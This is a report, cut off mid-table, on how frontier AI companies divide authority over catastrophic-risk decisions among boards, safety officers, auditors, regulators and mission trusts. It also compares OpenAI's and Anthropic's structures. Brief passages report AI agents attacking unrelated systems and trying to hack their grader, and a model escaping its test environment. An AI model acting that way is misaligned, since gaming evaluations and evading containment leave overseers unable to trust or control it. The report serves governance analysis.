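# How frontier AI companies assign authority over catastrophic-risk decisions: boards, safety teams and outside assessment

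## Catastrophic AI risk as a decision for a company

A frontier AI company develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the most prominent; Meta, xAI and developers in China and Europe compete with them. Their models write software and work for long stretches without supervision, and some of the people who build them say later versions could kill very many people or slip out of human control. The decision to build, use and sell such a model rests first with the company, so how it divides power among owners, directors, managers and staff has become a matter of public safety.

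Catastrophic risk means the risk of very large harms, which laws and company policies usually define by a number of deaths or an amount of damage. Existential safety has the narrower aim of preventing AI from causing human extinction or a permanent, worldwide loss of human control. An AI-assisted attack that killed ten thousand people would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could learn from it and change the rules, which nobody could do after an existential failure.

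Some of the warnings come from the companies' own leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named three routes to disaster, Semafor reported: AI seizing power, autocratic states using it for repression, and individuals building biological weapons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) pointed to an incident that year involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, without being asked to, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by someone whose company sells AI systems, and he acknowledges that critics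 hear hype in such warnings.

### The decisions, in order

A company faces six main decisions over the life of a model, and a late decision costs something different at each.

1. Starting a large training run. Once training ends, the model exists as a file that a thief can copy, and the company has spent a great deal of money that it will want to recover. In November 2026 Anthropic put off its next run by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve the security around its models and the quality of their alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduced the announcement. Had the company made that decision in February, it would have been guarding a finished model with the weaker security.

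2. Using the model internally. Staff give a new model access to code and networks, often well before any customer sees it. What a late decision loses is containment. The OpenAI agents did their damage while a grader was still scoring them, and Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, broke out of its own testing environment, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*.

3. Letting the model help build its successor. Models already write most of the code at major AI companies, as Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, observed, so this decision rarely has a clear starting date. Amodei's fear is that the process, called recursive self-improvement, will outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. If the company hesitates too long, a flaw in one model may pass into the next before anyone finds it, and the staff who might have found it may no longer be able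 to follow the work.

4. Releasing it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can still cut users off. A company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot get them back. In either case a refusal that comes after launch does nothing about what users have already done.

5. Restricting or withdrawing it. Misuse goes on for as long as the company hesitates. Meanwhile more customers build the model into their own products, which makes withdrawal harder to carry out.

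6. Pausing development altogether. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but added that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that safe AI was possible, "we would stop". The sentence leaves open who "we" are. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, takes the opposite view: companies should pause research and development as soon as possible, to buy time for an international agreement. The two agree that time matters. Amodei's own case for slowing down rests on gaining a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and a pause that begins after that point cannot supply it.

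Outsiders mostly see the fourth decision. A safety body whose powers begin at release has no say in the first three.

### Who runs a corporation

Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and remove the chief executive. The chief executive runs the company and, directly or through others, hires everyone else, including the safety staff. The details depend on where the company is incorporated, which for this subject is mostly Delaware. Anthropic, OpenAI's for-profit company and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are all incorporated there.

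Shareholders of a Delaware corporation elect directors for one-year terms unless the company has divided its board into classes with staggered terms (*Roven v. Cotter*, Delaware Court of Chancery). Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove any director, with or without cause. The board manages the business or directs those who do. It may delegate most of its powers to a committee, even one with a single director. The company's charter may also assign some of the board's powers to people outside it, which matters for the unusual ownership structures of OpenAI and Anthropic. In start-ups, the shareholders are often a few investment firms. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital investors take board seats along with their shares and, where they hold most of the votes,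 influence basic decisions such as the choice of senior managers.

Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the corporation rather than themselves, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, the "business judgment rule" means that a court will not second-guess a decision that directors without conflicts of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. Directors generally breach the duty of care only through gross negligence, and a company's charter may excuse them from paying damages even then.

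### The duty to watch for critical risks

The 1996 *Caremark* ruling added a duty of oversight. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, and must then monitor it.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) gave this duty some force. The case arose after listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people in 2015. According to the shareholder who sued, managers had received five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014, but the board had heard about none of them. The one time sanitation came up at a board meeting in 2014, a manager told the directors that an outside audit had gone well. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made one product. Blue Bell had safety manuals, audits and government inspections, but their results went to managers, and the board had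 no committee, schedule or rule that would have brought them to the directors.

By the same reasoning, dangerous capabilities look mission critical at a company that makes little except AI models, though less so at Alphabet or Meta, which have other large businesses. The argument was still untested in May 2026, when no Delaware court had decided a *Caremark* claim over AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). A ruling involving McDonald's has extended the oversight duty to officers within their own areas of responsibility (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026), so a chief executive or a head of safety could owe it too.

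In August 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against Boeing's directors, showing how little the duty of oversight demands. After two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, Boeing's board had created a safety committee of independent directors, and managers had presented safety risks at every board meeting (Wachtell Lipton, 2026). In January 2024, a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet in flight. Shareholders argued that the directors had ignored the warnings in those reports. The court held that directors are liable only if they knew they were failing in their duty, and it counted the volume of reporting in their favour. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and colleagues, whose firm represented Boeing, stresses that the court also separated legal compliance from business risk. Under that distinction, directors may not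 knowingly let the company break the law, but they can decide how much lawful risk it takes.

An AI company's directors are largely protected from liability if the board sets up a safety committee and reads its reports, even if the committee never changes a decision. Where no law forbids a dangerous release, a court would treat the decision to go ahead with one much like any other business judgment. Statutes that turn safety steps into legal duties therefore also widen what directors have to monitor. Suits against directors for failing to monitor seldom reach trial. A claim by Meta's shareholders in July 2025 was perhaps the first such claim against a public company's director to do so, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

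### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. This requirement seems like a large change for a company whose products might harm millions of strangers.

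Being a public benefit corporation makes less difference in court. The directors owe no duty to outsiders affected by the company's conduct. They satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that at least some sensible person could approve. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the required balance between shareholders' and other interests. At a private company worth $500 billion, that is $10 billion of stock. At a listed company, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless it has committed to do so.

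The Delaware Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026). MPower, a public benefit corporation, had raised money on terms that would lift two investors' combined stake from about 25% to 85%. Other shareholders, who owned nearly 30%, sued. Directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price for shareholders. The court held that this rule cannot apply to directors of a public benefit corporation, because the law requires them to weigh other interests too. It dismissed the suit. The shareholders had complained that nothing showed the directors had balanced those interests, but they were responsible for pleading facts and had never asked for the company's books. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing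 Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that an informed and disinterested board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility".

That protection applies whether a board delays a model for safety or releases it for revenue. This corporate form allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, but hardly anyone can force them to. That permission adds less than it seems to, since directors of an ordinary corporation could defend the same delay as good for the company's long-term value.

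### Formal and real authority

A person or body has formal authority when a charter, contract, policy or law gives them the power to make a decision. Real authority is the ability to make a decision that others in the company carry out and do not reverse, even when they oppose it.

Suppose a company's charter lets a committee of three directors veto any release. The committee learns on a Monday that a model will launch the next day. Engineers have used the model internally for two months, customers have signed contracts, and the only account of its risks is a 200-page report by staff whose boss wants to launch. The committee can still refuse, but its members cannot check the report overnight, have no expert of their own to ask, and would have to defend to colleagues and investors a decision they cannot explain, so they approve the release. Although the committee had the legal power to stop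 the launch, the managers who set the date effectively made the decision. Three weeks' notice and one independent adviser would have put the committee in a stronger position, with no change to the charter.

Blue Bell's board similarly had full legal power over the factories but no test results. Directors can also lose real authority after they use it, because shareholders who dislike a decision can replace them. Real authority can belong to someone with no formal power, such as a security chief whose objections have always been enough to delay a launch.

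### Why ordinary oversight fits badly

Corporate oversight works best when the people who own a company suffer from its mistakes. Blue Bell's shareholders lost money when its customers fell ill, so they had a reason to sue. A catastrophe caused by AI would mostly harm people with no shares and no vote. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however large the damage, but they keep the gains if a gamble succeeds. The same mismatch appears in technical standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas safety standards treat it as the probability and severity of harm to people. A company can therefore manage risks to its own objectives well while neglecting the risk of harm to people.

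Oversight also relies on experience. Advice to boards in the *CLS Blue Sky Blog* compares AI risk to credit risk, which a good bank manages by pricing its loans correctly and holding reserves against the bad ones. The comparison is sensible for a company that uses AI in its business, but less so for catastrophic risk, because banks have seen thousands of defaults and no reserve covers the loss of human control. Courts also look to past events. In the Boeing case, a warning counted as a red flag only if it was "sufficiently similar" to the disaster that followed, which is a hard test to meet for a disaster without precedent. Directors can't simply defer to experts either, since Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI risks, and most AI-specific standards predate these systems.

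Waiting also hurts a company's business immediately. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Managers can estimate the revenue that a delay loses, but nobody can show them the accident it prevented. Amodei does see a commercial incentive to act responsibly. He says many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and once a few of them had told the companies they turned down, those companies became much more interested in the practice too. He bases this on his own experience of hiring, and in the same passage he acknowledges that the race to the bottom is "very real".

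## Assigning responsibility in writing: what laws and codes require

Managers at an AI company face daily pressure to avoid delays, so arguing for caution has to be somebody's job. For each serious risk, the company needs to name an owner, someone to challenge the owner, someone to check that both did their work, and a body to oversee all three. European and American rules now require AI companies to put some of this in writing, but differ in how much they prescribe.

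### The three lines model

Banks and many other businesses divide risk management by the three lines model. The first line is the managers whose activities create the risk. In a bank, the head of lending is responsible for the risk of bad loans because she decides who gets a loan. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists, who set limits, measure the risk and object when the first line takes too much of it. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board and not to the managers it checks. It provides assurance, meaning evidence from someone independent of the work that risk controls exist and function. The standard versions of the model come from the Institute of Internal Auditors. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) cites the institute's 2013 and 2020 papers.

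Jonas Schuett applied the three lines model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The people who run research and product development form the first line, since their teams build the AI systems. Schuett expects the model to expose risks that nobody covers, make risk management more effective and help directors oversee management. He argues for the third line, internal audit, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023).

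The model's record in banking is a reason for caution. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had given many banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities had blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and audit had formal authority but lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money.

### Commitment 8 of the European code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", its term for very large-scale harm from the most advanced models. These companies must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act leaves open who inside the company should do all this. A voluntary code of practice is more specific, in a chapter drafted by independent experts: Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code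 of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. Its Commitment 8 separates four responsibilities and describes a standard way to assign them:

- Oversight of the whole process goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- Ownership goes to the executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They hand narrower duties to the managers below them.
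- Support and monitoring, which includes carrying out risk assessments, goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer. That executive must not also run research, product development or other work that creates the risk.
- Assurance goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, who reports to the board or independent body on whether the controls are adequate, with outside help where appropriate.

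A company that follows this arrangement is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly. Companies may instead choose another arrangement that suits their structure, and small companies can use a lighter version with a single director in place of the committee.

Commitment 8 also requires that those who hold the four responsibilities get suitable staff, money, information and computing power, and that the company's governing bodies oversee the allocation. Computing power matters because tests for dangerous capabilities can run on the same chips as research. A safety team that has to borrow those chips from the head of research will have to test on that person's schedule.

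The aim for risk culture is that the people responsible take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. Signs of this include leaders who explain the company's safety policy to staff, room to question decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they know how to raise a concern and feel comfortable doing so. Unlike most statements about culture, surveys give a board a number it can follow from year to year.

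Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code (European Commission, 2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer had signed as of August 2025. The Act binds companies that sell such models in Europe whether or not they sign the code. Companies that do not sign can show compliance by other suitable means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), and they do not have to adopt the code's four roles.

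Enforcement of the Act began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks after enforcement began, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for companies whose models carry systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Fines apply to breaches of the Act, not the code, but a signatory that ignored Commitment 8 would weaken its evidence that it complies with the Act.

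The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The unit also depends on what companies tell it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported his complaint in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

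### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover the same group of companies in nearly the same words. The laws are California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Their main duties fall on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

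All three define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
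- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers risks from developing, storing, using and releasing a model. It has no higher tier for existential risk, so a company may use the same procedure for an accident that injures 51 people and for a permanent loss of human control.

Large developers must publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. The framework must describe the company's thresholds, meaning the levels of capability or risk that trigger a stated action. It must also cover how the company reviews the evidence when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally", how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the chance that a model evades oversight. Developers do not have to carry out such a review before a training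 run.

The framework must describe "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The three laws have only this clause where Commitment 8 has four roles. A company could probably satisfy it by explaining in one paragraph that the chief executive decides after hearing from the safety team, although New York requires a description "in detail".

The laws differ more in timing, checking and penalties:

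| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Who receives summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
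| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Companies must submit the summaries of internal-use risk every three months unless they arrange another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential, so the public learns how a company says it handles internal use but not what it found. Incident reporting also has a gap. If a model escapes control without hurting anyone or causing a catastrophe, the company has to report it only if, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

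An earlier draft of California's law would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted law doesn't require them. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

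Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, then reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

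New York requires less checking, but it can tighten its rules more easily because the new office can consider further reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. New York and Illinois also require private companies to give the state the names of everyone who owns 5% or more, which may help officials see who has influence over a board.

In each state, only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking these duties. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European penalty would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

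The state laws may not survive in their present form. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly doing so. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* covered a bipartisan proposal that would create federal duties on catastrophic risk and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. The privacy group EPIC was still contesting such moves in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

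### A responsibility table for one risk

Suppose an invented company, Northmere, faces the risk of recursive self-improvement because its model is getting good at AI research and may soon do most of the work of building its successor. Northmere keeps a set of 200 research tasks that each take a researcher about a week. It sets its threshold at 100 tasks completed without help, beyond which a person must review every change the model makes to training code.

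| Responsibility | Who holds it | What they do about this risk | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Head of research | Decides which projects the model works on, applies the limits and stops the work if they fail | Chief executive |
| Daily ownership | Manager of the training team | Keeps a log of the model's changes and assigns a reviewer to each | Head of research |
| Challenge | Chief risk officer | Runs the 200 tasks on every new version, reports the score and objects in writing if the limits look too weak | Chief executive, with direct access to the risk committee |
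| Checking | Head of internal audit | Confirms each quarter that the tests took place as written and that reviewers really read the changes | Risk committee |
| Oversight | Risk committee of three outside directors | Approves the threshold, sees every score and checks that the chief risk officer has enough staff and computing time | Full board |

The head of research owns the risk because she can stop the work that creates it. She also has the most to gain from continuing that work, since a model that automates research makes her own department faster. Someone else therefore runs the tests.

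Now the chief risk officer resigns, and the head of research takes over his duties until the company finds a replacement. The next version of the model completes 97 tasks, and the graders can't agree on eight more. If the head of research counts three of the eight as passes, the limits apply and she will miss the July date she has promised for the next model. She may well decide honestly, but no other executive is responsible for challenging her decision, and an auditor who checks only whether the company ran the tests as written will find nothing wrong. Commitment 8's standard arrangement rules out one person holding both roles, but the state laws don't mention it.

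Even when every post is filled, a risk can be left with no one responsible for it. Northmere's infrastructure team runs a coding assistant for all staff and switches it to the new model, as it does with each new version. By summer the assistant is writing much of the code that trains the successor. The head of research considers the assistant infrastructure's responsibility, while the head of infrastructure considers it an office tool. The chief risk officer has the test scores, but the limits apply to research projects, and nobody proposed this use of the assistant as one.

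Northmere could close the gap by assigning responsibility for the risk according to what the model does, regardless of where in the company it is used. It could then write one name beside each of the six decisions in a model's life, from training to a general pause. It should be as suspicious of an entry that says "shared" as of a blank one.

### Does this only produce paperwork?

A company could document who is responsible for catastrophic-risk decisions without changing how it makes them. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance, found only partial or vague alignment, and questioned whether rules centred on disclosure are adequate for catastrophic risk. Under the statutes, a company writes its own framework and chooses its own thresholds, so it can keep its commitments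 by promising little. It can also weaken the framework or the thresholds later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

Defenders of these duties can answer that a written promise has legal consequences. A large developer violates state law if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it. The fine is small, but a board may worry more that publishing a safety procedure makes it a matter of legal compliance rather than business risk, a distinction drawn in the Boeing case. Naming the executive responsible for a risk also helps, because after an accident that executive can't easily say it was a colleague's job.

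Illinois's audit requirement answers the paperwork objection more directly. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the audit as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that the processes work as intended. An auditor who has to assess the "empowerment" of senior staff could reasonably ask when the chief risk officer last delayed anything, which would help show whether the officer has real authority. But the audit checks compliance, not whether the thresholds are sensible, and because the duty doesn't begin until 2028, nobody knows how thorough the audits will be. Until then, the objection is strong against the state laws but weaker against Commitment 8, which at least separates the person who challenges a risk from the person who profits from taking it.

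### What none of these texts requires

None of these texts requires a company to have a body that can overrule the chief executive. The board committee in Commitment 8 oversees the risk process, but the commitment gives it no veto over a training run or a release. The chief risk officer can object, but no provision specifies who decides if the head of research disagrees. At Northmere the dispute would go to the chief executive, who can also dismiss the chief risk officer.

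The state laws also don't require directors to see a model's test results before release. Whistleblower rules in California and Illinois do require companies to tell directors, at least once a quarter, about safety concerns that staff raise through anonymous internal channels. The European code tells signatories to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable, but each company sets its own criteria and makes the judgment itself.

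The European Commission, an outside regulator, can order a model off the market, but only in Europe. If a company's own framework leaves the decision to the chief executive, he or she can hear every objection, judge the risk acceptable and go ahead without breaking any of these rules.

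## Deciding who appoints and removes the directors

The board can dismiss a chief executive who judges a risk acceptable and goes ahead, so the last check inside a company lies with whoever chooses the board. In an ordinary corporation, shareholders choose it, and they would bear little of the harm from a catastrophe.

None of the leading American AI developers lets ordinary shareholders choose its directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit parent elects the whole board. At Anthropic, a trust chooses some of the directors and the company's founders choose the rest. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI. Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, a listed company whose founders hold most of the votes.

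Whoever chooses the directors should have nothing to gain from a reckless launch and should be able to keep a dismissal from being reversed. Few people meet both conditions, because those with influence over the investors and staff a company depends on usually own a lot of its shares.

### Founders with most of the votes

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owns roughly an eighth of the company but controls about three-fifths of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. He can elect every director and remove any who oppose him.

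The case for founder control is that a founder can act against investors' wishes. Zuckerberg spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality while shareholders complained, and they could not stop him. He could likewise hold back a model for a year if he became convinced that it was dangerous. Investors don't seem to suffer much from such arrangements. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that went public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4.

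The weakness is that the final decision depends on one person's judgment. If Zuckerberg thinks a risk is small, Meta's directors can argue with him or resign, but they can't overrule him for long.

Elon Musk's xAI shows how easily a founder can drop a safeguard. The company started in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation and gave up that status the following year, with no outside body in a position to object. It has since become part of SpaceX, which Musk also controls.

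### A unit inside a listed company

Google bought DeepMind, a London research laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would have given the laboratory more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to one. In 2023, Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI team to form Google DeepMind.

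Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who reports to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes that elect that board.

Alphabet can delay a model with less damage than a company that sells only AI models, because most of its revenue comes from advertising. As a long-established listed company, it also has an audit committee, an internal audit function and duties to disclose risks to investors.

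Alphabet's directors oversee search, advertising, cloud computing and self-driving cars as well as AI, and none of them is elected specifically to oversee AI models. If Hassabis wanted to delay a model and Pichai did not, Hassabis would have no separate board to appeal to. DeepMind's failed negotiations with Google for more independence suggest that a laboratory can expect little of it once a parent company owns it.

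### Guardians without shares

OpenAI and Anthropic both took the more unusual step of giving power over the board to people whose job is to protect a mission. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's made a similar arrangement when Unilever bought it in 2000. The two companies agreed that an independent board would look after Ben & Jerry's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Fortune (2026) reported that seven American states responded by selling a total of almost $1 billion of pension-fund holdings in Unilever.

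The legal scholar Jesse Fried told Fortune that the independent board's members "could do whatever they wanted", however much it hurt Unilever, and that Unilever couldn't easily remove them. He called the arrangement ill-considered and had assumed nobody would copy it. Fortune compared it to OpenAI's structure before the 2025 restructuring, when nonprofit directors controlled a for-profit subsidiary.

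Fried's objection to a board that can cost investors money is a good one for an ice cream company, but it carries less weight for catastrophic risk, because a guardian without that power can't stop a profitable launch. The rest of the Ben & Jerry's case is more worrying for OpenAI and Anthropic. The independent board had the formal authority to make a decision that hurt Unilever, but it couldn't make that decision last. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who went on selling in the territory over the board's objections.

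### OpenAI's nonprofit parent

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no owners and must use its assets for its stated purpose. OpenAI's purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most kinds of valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Computing power cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and capped what investors could earn from it. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary.

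As OpenAI raised more money, investors wanted ordinary shares with no cap on returns. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a for-profit company run the business while the nonprofit held shares in it and funded charitable work. Critics objected that the nonprofit would give up control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

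A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors when they misuse its assets, so the state attorney general does that instead. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, which gave the attorneys general of both states leverage because either could have challenged the deal in court.

OpenAI completed its recapitalisation in October 2025. Investors exchanged their capped claims for ordinary shares, and the business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, the Foundation holds 26% of the shares, and a memorandum with California's attorney general establishes that it can appoint and remove every director of the company. The owners of the other 74% therefore can't elect any directors. The memorandum also gives the Foundation's Safety and Security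 Committee the power to halt a release.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also set conditions, including that the company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This is stricter than the balancing of interests that the law requires of other public benefit corporations. The conditions also gave two public officials a reason to keep monitoring the company.

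On paper, the Foundation has the strongest control of any body in this comparison. If the chief executive insisted on a dangerous launch, a majority of the Foundation's directors could vote to replace the company's directors, and the new directors could then dismiss the chief executive. No investor could block any of these steps.

However, many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation met to consider removing the company's directors, many of its own directors would be deciding whether to remove themselves, probably over a plan they had already approved. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considers the settlement better than the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

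OpenAI has reduced the overlap a little. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined that board in September 2026. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Both men can therefore judge the company's decisions without having made them, but two directors can't remove a board by themselves.

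The Foundation's 26% stake creates another conflict, because the Foundation depends on it to fund its charitable work. The stake was worth about $130 billion at the company's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, and a long delay would shrink the Foundation's endowment. Directors who would resist greed might still oppose a delay because they sincerely believe that the lost grants would have saved more lives than the delay.

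Nobody outside the Foundation elects its directors. If they neglect the mission, the only outsiders with clear power to act are the attorneys general, who have many other duties. OpenAI has to publish little about its governance, as Aprill notes, so even the attorneys general may learn of a problem late.

### Anthropic's trust before the listing

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. The trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, whose only real use is to elect directors. According to Anthropic (2026), they personally own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. A trustee therefore loses no money when a delay costs the company revenue.

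Under the charter at the time, the trust's power would grow in stages until it could elect three of five directors. The last stage would come in May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. By one count the company had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024, so the trust could probably have chosen a majority in 2025, but it took longer. The trust appointed its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024 and added the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025.

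In February 2026 the trust gained the right to elect four directors on a board of seven. It gained its first majority on April 14, when it filled the fourth of those seats with Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Kreps resigned on May 22, ending the majority after a little over five weeks.

The seat was still empty in October. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, set out the board as it stood on October 7:

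- Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.
- Investors with voting preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital.
- The trust had elected Hastings, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and had one seat to fill.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026 and adopted a new charter for the occasion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before the sale, describes five classes of stock:

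| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (a single share) | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
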